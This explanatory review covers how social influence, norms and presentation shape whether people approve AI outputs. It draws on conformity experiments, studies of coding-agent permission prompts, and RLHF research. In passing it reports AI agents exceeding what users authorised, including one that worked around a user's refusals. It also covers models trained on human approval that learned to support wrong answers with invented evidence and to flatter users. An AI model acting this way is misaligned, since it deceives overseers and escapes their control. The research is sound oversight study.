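# How peer behaviour, norms and presentation affect human approval of AI outputs

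## What approval is and how other people can influence it

Human approval is a common safeguard when people use artificial intelligence (AI). Approval is a person's decision to accept what an AI system has written or recommended, or to let it take an action it has proposed. The person who decides is the reviewer. Reviewers seldom decide on the output alone. They may know what colleagues did with similar outputs, they have some idea of what people in their position normally do, and they see the output in a particular wording and layout. Any information about what other people decided, think or usually do is a peer cue. Psychologists have studied peer cues for about a century, mostly in settings far from AI. Few studies have directly tested how these cues affect approval of AI outputs, so much of what we can say about it is inferred from other settings.

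### Three decisions under one name

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write software and operate tools such as a command line. Midway through a task, it may stop and ask the developer to allow or deny an action, such as running a command that deletes a directory. This request is called a permission prompt. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more for *Let the Agent Do It?*, describe such requests as covering commands, changes to files and access to outside resources. The developer is approving an action, and its effects may never appear in the finished code.

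Accepting advice is different, because the AI only offers an opinion on a question that the reviewer has to answer anyway. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) gives the example of an analyst who receives an AI's verdict of "match" and must decide whether the evidence supports it. According to the paper, the analyst's assessment of the recommendation gets mixed up with their assessment of the evidence.

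Another form of approval is merging or publishing, where the reviewer decides whether a finished piece of work reaches other people. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the software company Adobe uses the agent to build and check pricing and promotional pages for more than 90 countries. Engineers then review the finished pull requests (sets of proposed changes to shared code).

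The same person can be careful in one of these roles and careless in another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The share among the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These are self-reports from volunteers, but they are a reason not to assume that a peer cue that changes how people merge code will also change how they answer permission prompts.

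### Norms, and two reasons to follow other people

A textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, describes social norms as shared beliefs about "what we do or should do" in a given setting. This definition combines two kinds of norm. A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do, and an injunctive norm is what people in the group approve or disapprove of. On a software team, the descriptive norm may be that everyone allows commands without reading them, while the injunctive norm is that nobody should. Accurate messages about the behaviour and about the disapproval would then push a new team member in opposite directions.

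Social proof is treating other people's behaviour as evidence of what is right. In W. P. Carey School's *The gentle science of persuasion, part three*, the psychologist Robert Cialdini says it is stronger when there are many other people and when they are similar to oneself. One of his examples is a 1982 study in which researchers collected for charity door to door and showed residents a list of neighbours who had already given. The longer the list, the more likely residents were to give. The study can only show that the list raised compliance, because a donation has no correct answer. When people decide whether to approve an AI output, there usually is a better and a worse answer, and a cue that raises compliance may move them towards either.

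Why would anyone follow the list? Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, gave the distinction that psychologists still use. Informational influence is influence "to accept information obtained from another as evidence about reality". Normative influence is influence to conform with another person's positive expectations, which in practice means going along to be accepted or to avoid ridicule or blame. Suppose a developer sees that forty colleagues allowed a certain command. She may conclude that the command is probably safe, or she may keep her doubts and allow it because she does not want to be the one who holds up the release. Her click is identical in both cases. (If everyone after her copies earlier clicks and ignores their own evidence, the result is an informational cascade.)

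A cue is descriptive or injunctive depending on its content, and informational or normative depending on why it works. A plain report of what most people do is a descriptive cue, but it can work for either informational or normative reasons.

Deutsch and Gerard wrote that people can revise a judgement in response to "a measuring or computing machine" in the same way as they do in response to another person's judgement. Their example was a person who judges two lines by eye and then learns that a trusted instrument disagrees. On this view, an AI's recommendation exerts informational influence before any colleague is involved, and any peer cue is a further influence.

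### Asch's lines

The best-known evidence on both kinds of influence comes from experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch, described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Seven to nine young men sat in a classroom and took turns saying aloud which of three lines on a card matched a line on another card. The wrong lines were off by at least three quarters of an inch. All but one of the men were working for the experimenter. The real subject sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else's answer before giving his own. On 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer.

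*Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956), a fuller account published a year later, reports that 37 students in a control group who judged these lines alone got 0.7% of the answers wrong. The 123 subjects who faced a unanimous majority got 36.8% wrong. About a quarter of those subjects never gave in, and slightly more than a quarter gave in on eight or more of the twelve rounds.

Nearly two thirds of the answers were therefore correct despite the pressure. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists present their findings, rightly objects that the usual retelling leaves this out. The peers also did some good. When the majority answered correctly, Asch's subjects made 3 errors in 738 judgements, while the control group made 6 in 222 on the same lines. The counts are tiny, but the direction is what one would expect if people treat other people's answers as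 information and sometimes gain by it.

In Asch's line-judging experiments, subjects erred only a quarter as often when one other person in the room gave the correct answers as they did against a unanimous group. Errors also fell, to 9%, when Asch planted a dissenter who was even further from the truth than the majority. This dissenter gave no useful information about the lines, so breaking the unanimity seems to have been enough to free people to say what they saw. The size of the majority mattered much less. One opponent produced 3.6% errors, two produced 13.6%, three produced 31.8%, and larger groups added little. A screen showing "49 approved, 1 rejected" might therefore affect people quite differently from one showing "50 approved", although Asch's dissenters were physically present.

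Asch's interviews found both belief and fear of standing out among the men who yielded. Some had concluded "I am wrong, they are right", and others thought that the difference revealed a defect in themselves which they had to hide. Better evidence comes from a variation in which the majority spoke aloud but the subject wrote his answer down. Errors fell from 36.8% to 12.5%, so the need to answer in front of the group accounts for a large part of the effect. The remaining errors don't reflect belief alone, because all but one of the 14 subjects assumed that the experimenter would compare their written answers with the majority's.

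Deutsch and Gerard had 101 students at New York University judge the lengths of lines, once with the lines in view and once from memory. Across the two series, the others in the group were unanimously wrong on 24 answers. Subjects who sat face to face with three confederates made an average of 7.1 errors in the direction of the group. Those who sat behind partitions, answered by button and saw the supposed answers of others as lights made 5.9. In another condition, the experimenters kept the partitions but promised theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors, and the average rose to 12.5. Because the prize rewarded accuracy, the subjects' loyalty to the group lowered the group's own score. Seven of the fifteen people in this condition said, without being asked, that they had felt obliged to the others.

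The 5.9 errors behind partitions are the main evidence for informational influence, since people judging alone make hardly any. A little normative pressure probably remained, because some subjects didn't understand that they were anonymous. Deutsch and Gerard also found that subjects made fewer errors (2.5 face to face and 1.4 behind partitions) when they wrote down and signed their own judgement before seeing anyone else's. Each of these conditions had only 11 to 15 people, so the order of the figures is more reliable than their exact values.

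Asch's main result has been replicated. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment with 210 students at the University of Bern and analysed the results of 202. Each student sat among five confederates, who answered wrongly in six of ten rounds. The error rate was 33%. It fell to 25% when the experimenters paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer, so the small payment weakened the effect but did not remove it. Franzen and Mader also cite an earlier meta-analysis of 44 close replications, in which the average error rate was 25%. The Bern subjects were students among strangers, and Franzen and Mader say that larger payments might weaken the effect further.

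Applying Asch's line experiments to AI outputs takes some care. Asch chose a task that people get right when alone, whereas a reviewer of a long code change or a medical recommendation often has real doubts. Deutsch and Gerard found somewhat more conformity when subjects judged from memory, which suggests that doubt makes people easier to influence. But they argued, without data, that people have little reason to trust others when they see that everyone is just as unsure. Incentives may also work differently on hard tasks. In an eyewitness experiment by Baron and colleagues, summarised by Franzen and Mader, payment for accuracy reduced conformity on easy tasks and increased it on hard ones, though the sample was small. Most peer cues in software involve no one else in the room. Asch proposed the version closest to this, in which the experimenter merely tells a subject how a group had judged,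 but left it to later work.

### Sensitivity, threshold and two kinds of error

In Asch's experiment the group was wrong by design, so conforming was always a mistake. A reviewer of AI outputs can make two kinds of mistake, approving an output they should have rejected (a false approval) or rejecting one they should have approved (a false rejection). When the AI gives advice, researchers call following wrong advice over-reliance and refusing correct advice under-reliance. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) describes over-reliance as a failure to detect erroneous or unfair outputs, but a reviewer can also over-rely by noticing that something is wrong and approving the output anyway.

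Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people tell signals from noise, keeps the noticing and the letting pass apart. Imagine that every output raises some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Harmful outputs raise more on average, but the two distributions overlap. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer tells good outputs from bad ones. In the simplest model, which *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out, both distributions are bell curves of equal width, and sensitivity is the distance between their means in standard deviations, written d' ("d-prime"). At d' = 0 the reviewer is guessing. The threshold is how much suspicion the reviewer needs before rejecting. One can recover d' from two observable rates:

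d' = z(share of harmful outputs rejected) − z(share of harmless outputs rejected)

where z turns a proportion into its position on a standard bell curve.

An invented example shows what this does to an approval rate. Of 1,000 outputs, 20 are harmful, and a reviewer rejects 60% of the harmful ones and 5% of the harmless ones. That makes 8 false approvals and 49 false rejections, and d' is 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. Now a notice saying "Most of your colleagues approve these" appears above every output. Because the notice is always the same, it contains no information about which 20 are harmful. Suppose it leaves d' at 1.9 and only raises the threshold, from 1.64 to 2.15 standard deviations above the average harmless output. The reviewer now rejects 40% of the harmful outputs and about 1.6% of the harmless ones. The last row of the table adds another invented reviewer, who has no notice but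 is better at spotting harm.

| Invented reviewer | Harmful rejected (of 20) | Harmless rejected (of 980) | False approvals | False rejections | Approval rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the notice | 12 | 49 | 8 | 49 | 93.9% | 1.9 |
| With the notice | 8 | about 16 | 12 | about 16 | 97.6% | 1.9 |
| Sharper reviewer, no notice | 16 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 97.6% | 3.2 |

The notice raises approval from about 94% to about 98% and lets through 50% more harmful outputs. Whether this is worse overall depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The reviewer makes 4 more false approvals and 33 fewer false rejections, which is better if one false approval does less harm than about eight false rejections, but worse if the harmful outputs delete databases. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a model of this type and similarly concludes that a general leaning towards accepting AI advice helps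 when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate.

Real cues can affect approval in more than one way. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task and lists prior beliefs and the perceived consequences of errors among the factors that shape how people interpret what they notice. Informational influence plausibly works through the beliefs ("these are usually fine") and normative influence through the perceived consequences ("I will look difficult if I reject this"), and both would move the threshold. A cue could also lower sensitivity if people who expect approval stop reading. It could make the final decision more accurate if it reported something a person had found in that particular output, such as a colleague's note that line 40 sends a password to an outside server.

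An approval rate alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. The last two reviewers in the table approve the same share of outputs, but one makes three times as many false approvals as the other. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts and reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work. It takes the 97% as a sign that many people click by reflex, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe commands. But in the invented example, a perfect reviewer would approve 98%. To tell whether review has improved or worsened, someone has to identify the harmful outputs, by planting known bad ones or checking decisions afterwards, and count both kinds of error.

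## Approving a coding agent's commands one at a time

In 2026 Anthropic planted a known bad request among Claude Code's permission prompts and counted how many testers approved it. These prompts contain no peer cues, so the results show how repetition and the form of a request affect approval without peer influence.

### What a permission prompt shows

In Claude Code's Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. Developers can allow or refuse the action, or tell the program to stop asking about that kind of command. They can also switch to auto mode, in which a second AI model checks actions and blocks those it classes as risky. Auto mode is now the default for interactive sessions, so people who want to decide on each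 action themselves have to choose Manual mode.

It is often hard to tell from a command's text what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A developer would have to read the script to judge the command properly. The paper lists uninformative prompts as a factor in 31 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 reports the agent had acted without asking, often because the user had switched prompts off rather than answer hundreds of them per session.

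### The study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

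Anthropic reports that 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command they were shown. The 95% interval is about 12% to 16%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed 6 commands that testers had refused.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
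| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers added very little to the check. They refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16 of its misses instead of 6. Requiring both to approve a command would have stopped 943 commands, compared with the 937 stopped by the check alone.

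The study counts only one kind of error, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic does not report how many ordinary commands the testers refused, so we can't tell whether they had low sensitivity or a high threshold for refusing. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier evaluation in which the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones by the company's own staff, so the check doesn't get its results by blocking everything. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised, and Anthropic warned against using it in place of careful human review on high-stakes systems.

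Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made that product the default. Simon Willison, a programmer who regularly comments on coding agents, wrote that "confirmation fatigue is real" and that he believed the check was better than constant approvals, but he wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security claims (Willison, 2026).

The setting may matter more than the conflict of interest. The testers were not working on their own code, and a person who approves a deletion on a machine set up for a study loses nothing. Some of the 910 may have understood the command and not cared. But people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, so the setting could bias the result in either direction.

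Anthropic's data from real work point in the same direction but are weaker evidence. Among sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But developers chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

### How much is due to repetition?

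Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The obvious explanation is habituation, in which people respond less to something as it keeps recurring.

But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the 5% come from different people. Anthropic does not explain what determined session length or when the swap happened. If testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts, more of them would be in the group that saw the command late, and that group would do worse even if nobody's attention had declined. Randomly assigning testers to an early or late swap, in sessions with the same number of prompts, would have shown whether attention declined.

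Testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session, so habituation during the session explains only a small part of the failure, even if it caused the whole decline. Testers may have already had the habit of approving commands from their own work.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows 400 people over time as they review pull requests written by AI agents, rather than individual commands, with 11,429 reviews in total. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the effort they put into line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Approval of pull requests written by humans fell over the same period in the same repositories, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general. They might still have learned, correctly, that the agents' work was usually acceptable. The paper does not report how many bad changes were approved,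 so its evidence that scrutiny declined is mainly the drop in commenting effort.

People can spot dangerous commands when they are looking for them. In an online game described in scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, players approved or blocked an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats. Over about 409,000 decisions, players missed about a third of the threats, but only 12% of the obviously destructive ones. They also blocked many safe commands, and 45% of the time they refused one that only clears old build files. Only about a fifth of players caught every threat while blocking no more than one in five safe commands.

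The game was not a controlled study, and its players and commands differed from Anthropic's. Still, the gap between 12% and 86% missed is so large that an inability to recognise dangerous commands probably doesn't explain the testers' result. The testers had no reason to expect a dangerous command, and nearly everything they had approved until then was harmless.

### Single commands and whole plans

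Users reject 3% of single prompts and 39% of plans. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely. People may do so, but the rates would differ even if they read both with equal care.

Plans probably need changes more often than single commands do. Most prompts concern routine commands with one sensible answer, while a plan contains many choices, any of which the user may dislike. Wu and colleagues asked developers why they step in while an agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they asked (51%). Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Users can spot the more common problems in a plan before any work starts, but usually not in a single command.

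Rejecting a plan is also milder than refusing a command. The option that counts as a rejection reads "No, keep planning", and the user then tells the agent what to change. If users asked for 64 revisions to 100 plans and then approved all 100, they would have rejected 64 of the 164 plans Claude Code showed them, or 39%, without abandoning any. Refusing a command is less clearly useful. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed had refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another route, and he could not tell whether it still respected his limits.

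The difference could also be larger because plans appear far less often than prompts, and because people who ask for a plan usually already want to review one.

The planted commands deserved refusal, but 86% of the testers approved them, so carelessness explains some of the low rejection rate for prompts, at least among the testers. Nobody has published a matching test for plans, in which an experimenter plants a serious fault and counts how many people notice it. Without one, the 39% figure for plans shows that users often want a different plan, but not necessarily that they would catch a dangerous one.

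### From 93% to 97%

The 97% approval rate comes from the August announcement. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put it at 93%. Both figures are shares of prompts, so someone who answers hundreds a week affects the rate more than someone who answers ten. Anthropic doesn't give the period or sample for either figure, or say whether clicking "don't ask again" counts as an approval.

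Rejections fell from 7% to 3%, but the published figures don't show why. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer bad commands. Auto mode was also introduced between the two measurements, and if cautious users moved to it, the users still answering manual prompts would be those who approve more.

Both figures also leave out commands that did not trigger a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Presumably people write such rules mostly for commands they would have approved anyway. If so, counting only prompts understates how much they allow.

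### Rules written in advance

If answering the same question repeatedly wears people out, they could answer it once and let the program apply the answer. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this in August 2026 on 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions on a day of travel. The day's tasks required 11 of them. The other 7, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

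One group decided whether to allow each action. In another, a model let 8 actions run and passed 10 to the person, including all 7 cases of overreach. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information).

| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach approved when asked | Overreach blocked overall |
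|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides each action | 34 | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40%) | 60% |
| Model screens first | 44 | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46%) | 54% |
| Person writes rules first | 35 | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (67%) | 40% |

The people who wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked about 20 percentage points less than those who decided each action (95% interval 8 to 32). The difference from the screening design was smaller and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

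Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to decide on actions one at a time, and they usually approved them. For private information, "never" would have blocked two cases of overreach and no required actions, but 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". Participants also received 56 prompts about things they had told Yan beforehand the assistant should never do, and they approved 24 of them.

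Yan's results count against the view that fewer prompts make people more careful. The screening group answered 10 prompts instead of 18, and Yan had told them that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure. They still approved slightly more overreach than the people who decided on all 18 actions. A session of 18 actions may be too short to tire anyone, so the finding does not rule out fatigue over weeks of work.

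Yan's participants who decided each action refused 60% of the overreaching ones, a much better result than that of Anthropic's testers. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount, recipient or data involved, and the participants' only task was to supervise the assistant. Overreach was also common, occurring in 7 of 18 actions. Any of these factors could have helped, but the comparison doesn't show how much each one did.

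An action can be overreach without being harmful. In the group that decided each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which is hard to call a false approval. The actions involved no real money or messages. Yan also recruited extra people for the rule-writing group only, which weakens the randomisation, although the gap was similar, at 25 points, among participants recruited earlier. It remains unclear why people approved more after writing their own rules.

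### What practitioners say they do

In October 2026, Salerno and colleagues reported on a survey of practitioners and interviews with them. Of the 107 respondents who answered the questions about permission prompts, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests kept looking alike and he "stopped caring".

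Some 77% of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% said the same of requests they did not expect. This is a reasonable way to use limited attention, if people really do it. But most testers approved Anthropic's planted commands, which were dangerous and presumably unexpected. The samples differ, and the survey respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the survey is better evidence of what practitioners intend than of what they do. Salerno and colleagues think the share of respondents who admitted to becoming less careful is probably an underestimate.

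Wu and colleagues found that, among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The association remained after adjustment for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have explained it because heavier users hear about more problems and face more prompts. Developers who inspected diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed in the code, were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other riskier types of action without close review. Having something specific to examine seems to help more than a general warning, though a survey can't show that inspecting diffs makes developers more careful.

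Any peer cue about agent permissions would also be based on these approvals. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that the 205 participants often made choices about sharing data with an agent that resembled those of other participants. Software can therefore predict permission choices partly from what similar users chose. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline. If two people both approve by reflex, their agreement is no evidence that either is right.

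By a rough calculation, one such approval would be weak evidence that a command is harmless. Suppose people approve 97% of harmless commands and 86.4% of dangerous ones. One person's approval then multiplies the odds that the command is harmless by 0.97/0.864, or about 1.12, while one person's refusal multiplies the odds that it is dangerous by 0.136/0.03, or about 4.5. It would take about thirteen independent approvals to offset one refusal. The exact values are unreliable because the calculation combines the approval rate of real users with the results of testers in an artificial setting. But the imbalance would appear wherever people approve nearly everything, and a message that most users allowed a command would then be true of almost every command, including the dangerous ones.

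## How wording, explanations and expressed confidence affect acceptance

Plain wording may have helped Yan's participants refuse more often than Anthropic's testers, but that comparison could not isolate the effect of wording. Experiments on AI advice give better evidence because some keep the answer fixed and change only how confident it sounds, how long it is, or whether it comes with reasons.

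### Stated confidence, length and fluency

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked people in the United States to estimate how likely an AI's answer was to be correct. In the experiment that varied the wording, 179 people each judged 40 answers to exam or trivia questions. Each answer had nine versions, which combined three levels of stated confidence ("I am sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am not sure") with three lengths. The long versions had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. The shortest had about nine words and gave only the answer and the stated confidence, without reasons.

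The experimenters spread the versions evenly over the questions, so stated confidence was unrelated to whether an answer was right. Participants still trusted answers more with each step up in stated confidence, and they also trusted answers with longer explanations more. To find out whether the extra words helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, Steyvers and colleagues calculated the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. Longer explanations therefore made people trust all answers more without helping them tell right from wrong.

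Stated confidence can help if it is accurate. The models' internal probabilities separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with scores of 0.75 to 0.78. Steyvers and colleagues reanalysed only the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability. In those cases, participants became better at telling which answers were likely to be right, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most knew too little about the subjects to choose better answers. When they departed from the AI's choice, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the AI. Accurate statements of uncertainty might be more useful to a reviewer who can pass doubtful outputs to a specialist.

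People also have to understand how a system expresses its uncertainty. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) showed 16 hospital staff AI forecasts of staffing needs, with and without a prediction interval, a shaded band showing the range of plausible values. Participants did poorly at identifying the days on which the forecast was most or least certain. The band lowered their confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale but had no measurable effect on how well they answered the other questions about the forecasts. People did understand the verbal hedges in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, which were less precise than a prediction interval.

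Fluency is harder to study because current models write fluently by default, and none of these experiments compared fluent advice with clumsy advice. The closest evidence comes from Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (*Reactive Writers*, 2026), who analysed 1,291 sessions in which people wrote their opinion of social media while a language model, instructed to take one side, suggested ways to continue their sentences. Topics raised in the suggestions were much more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the analysis accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. The 19 writers the researchers interviewed felt fully in control because they could always edit the result. Counting accepted suggestions would miss part of this influence, because writers can ignore a suggestion and still get the idea for their next paragraph from it.

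### Do people read the explanation?

In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) had people predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the students. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the reasons for it, shown as coloured highlights in the student's data, as a bar chart or as text.

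As a test, one explanation included a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the participants shown that explanation did not follow the instruction. In all of these cases the AI had agreed with the participant's first choice. Across the whole experiment, people took about half as long to make their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. It is sensible not to study the reasons for a conclusion one already holds, but this means explanations are unlikely to help people notice mistakes that they and the AI have both made.

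When the AI disagreed with participants, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. Text explanations multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 compared with no explanation, although the 95% interval runs from 2 to 22. The explanations did little to help people with no experience of AI tell correct suggestions from wrong ones. When given text explanations, this group followed 77% of the correct suggestions and 73% of the wrong ones. People with experience followed fewer of both, 51% of the correct suggestions and 37% of the wrong ones.

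This analysis was exploratory. Spillner and colleagues tested the text and the bar charts in a second round, with a different AI than in the first, so some of the apparent effect of text compared with no explanation may come from the change of AI.

Rollwagen and colleagues found no such effect among hospital staff. The 16 participants, 12 of whom managed ward schedules, considered six proposed shift changes with a short explanation and six without. Eye tracking showed that with explanations, the median share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 19% to 24%, while the share spent on the schedule fell from 71% to 64%. Participants accepted an average of 4.50 changes with explanations and 4.44 without. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the explanations reduced the need to check the schedule by eye, but the staff may also have checked less than they should have. The experiment did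 not score the proposals as good or bad, so we can't tell from the similar acceptance rates whether judgement stayed the same.

### An AI's reasons and a human majority

*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) adapted Asch's experiment to moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. On 12 of the 18 dilemmas, participants first heard an answer that went against the usual view. One group heard it from six confederates on a video call, a second from a synthetic voice they believed was an AI, and a third from the same voice with a sentence or two of moral argument added. Each group had about 41 people.

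On the researchers' index, where a lower score means more conformity, the score was 1.12 for the human majority, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.56 for the AI without reasons. The first two scores did not differ significantly, but the groups were too small to establish that they were equal. The index itself is a bigger problem, because it measures how far a person's answers lie from "predicted" answers, which, according to Venerina and colleagues, came from a control group that heard no one else's opinion. If so, a low score should mean that people resisted the influence. The researchers' reading makes sense only if the predicted answers were those of the majority or the AI. Other evidence makes that more likely, because 56% of the spoken answers in the human-majority group differed from what the same people wrote privately, which suggests that the majority did sway what they said aloud.

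In the group that heard the AI's reasons, spoken and written answers differed only 2.6% of the time. Venerina and colleagues conclude that the AI's arguments changed people's minds, whereas people merely went along with the human majority. But the rate was even lower (0.8%) in the group that heard the AI without reasons, which they say mostly kept its own opinions. Matching spoken and written answers show that people weren't pretending, but can't show that they had changed their minds. Because these dilemmas have no agreed correct answer, the experiment can't show whether the AI's reasons made anyone's judgement better or worse.

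### Why the results differ

Differences in what participants already knew probably explain much of the disagreement. The people who judged exam answers in Steyvers and colleagues' study had little besides tone and length to judge by. The ward managers rated their own scheduling experience at 4.8 out of 5 and could see the schedule. The dropout study fits this explanation because novices were easier to persuade than people with AI experience, although experience with AI is different from knowledge of the task.

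The explanations also differed in how much they added. A typical one in the scheduling study was "reduction of overstaffing", which planners could often see for themselves, while the moral arguments may have raised considerations that participants had not thought of. People also had more reason to read an explanation when the AI contradicted them, so explanations will tend to show little effect in studies where the AI mostly confirms what people think.

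Measurement may explain some of the difference. A confidence rating can rise by a few points without changing any decisions. A study of 16 people who each accept or reject six items could also easily miss a moderate effect, so the scheduling result is weak evidence that explanations make no difference to experts.

### Models that learn from people's approval

If people approve confident and detailed answers more readily, a model trained on their approval may learn to write that way. Developers commonly train models on human approval using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer adjusts the first model so that its outputs get higher predicted ratings.

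Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects the people who check a model's outputs. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. They trained the question-answering model with two kinds of ratings, general preferences from a public website and evaluations of the question-answering task itself. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests, because their evaluators mostly wrote simple tests themselves. Then 35 people with experience of reading tasks and 10 students who could program judged outputs from before and after training, without being told which were which.

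| Task and training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific ratings | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 points |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training than before. For the programs, approval and the evaluators' error rate both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all of the extra approvals went to programs that did not work. With the task-specific ratings, errors rose by much more than approvals, so evaluators must also have rejected more correct answers. Evaluators lost sensitivity, whereas in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, greater length made people more trusting but no worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

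After training, the question-answering model more often supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programs contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for. They were also less readable, yet people approved them more often, so fluency alone can't explain what makes an output convincing.

Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which is more than most people can read in that time. They would presumably have caught more errors with more time. The models were also small and are now several generations old, so the percentages don't describe current systems.

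Later work has mostly examined why this happens and a related problem, sycophancy, in which a model agrees with users at the expense of the truth. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation of Wen and colleagues' results. It reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with general preferences, and argues that a small flaw in the reward can make a model switch abruptly to a more persuasive style. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the conditions under which preference data push a model towards agreement. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), an earlier analysis of Anthropic's preference data found that raters tended to favour responses that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because it flattered users excessively. This evidence supports the general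 mechanism, but it doesn't show how often people wrongly approve the outputs of newer models.

### Asking for a written reason

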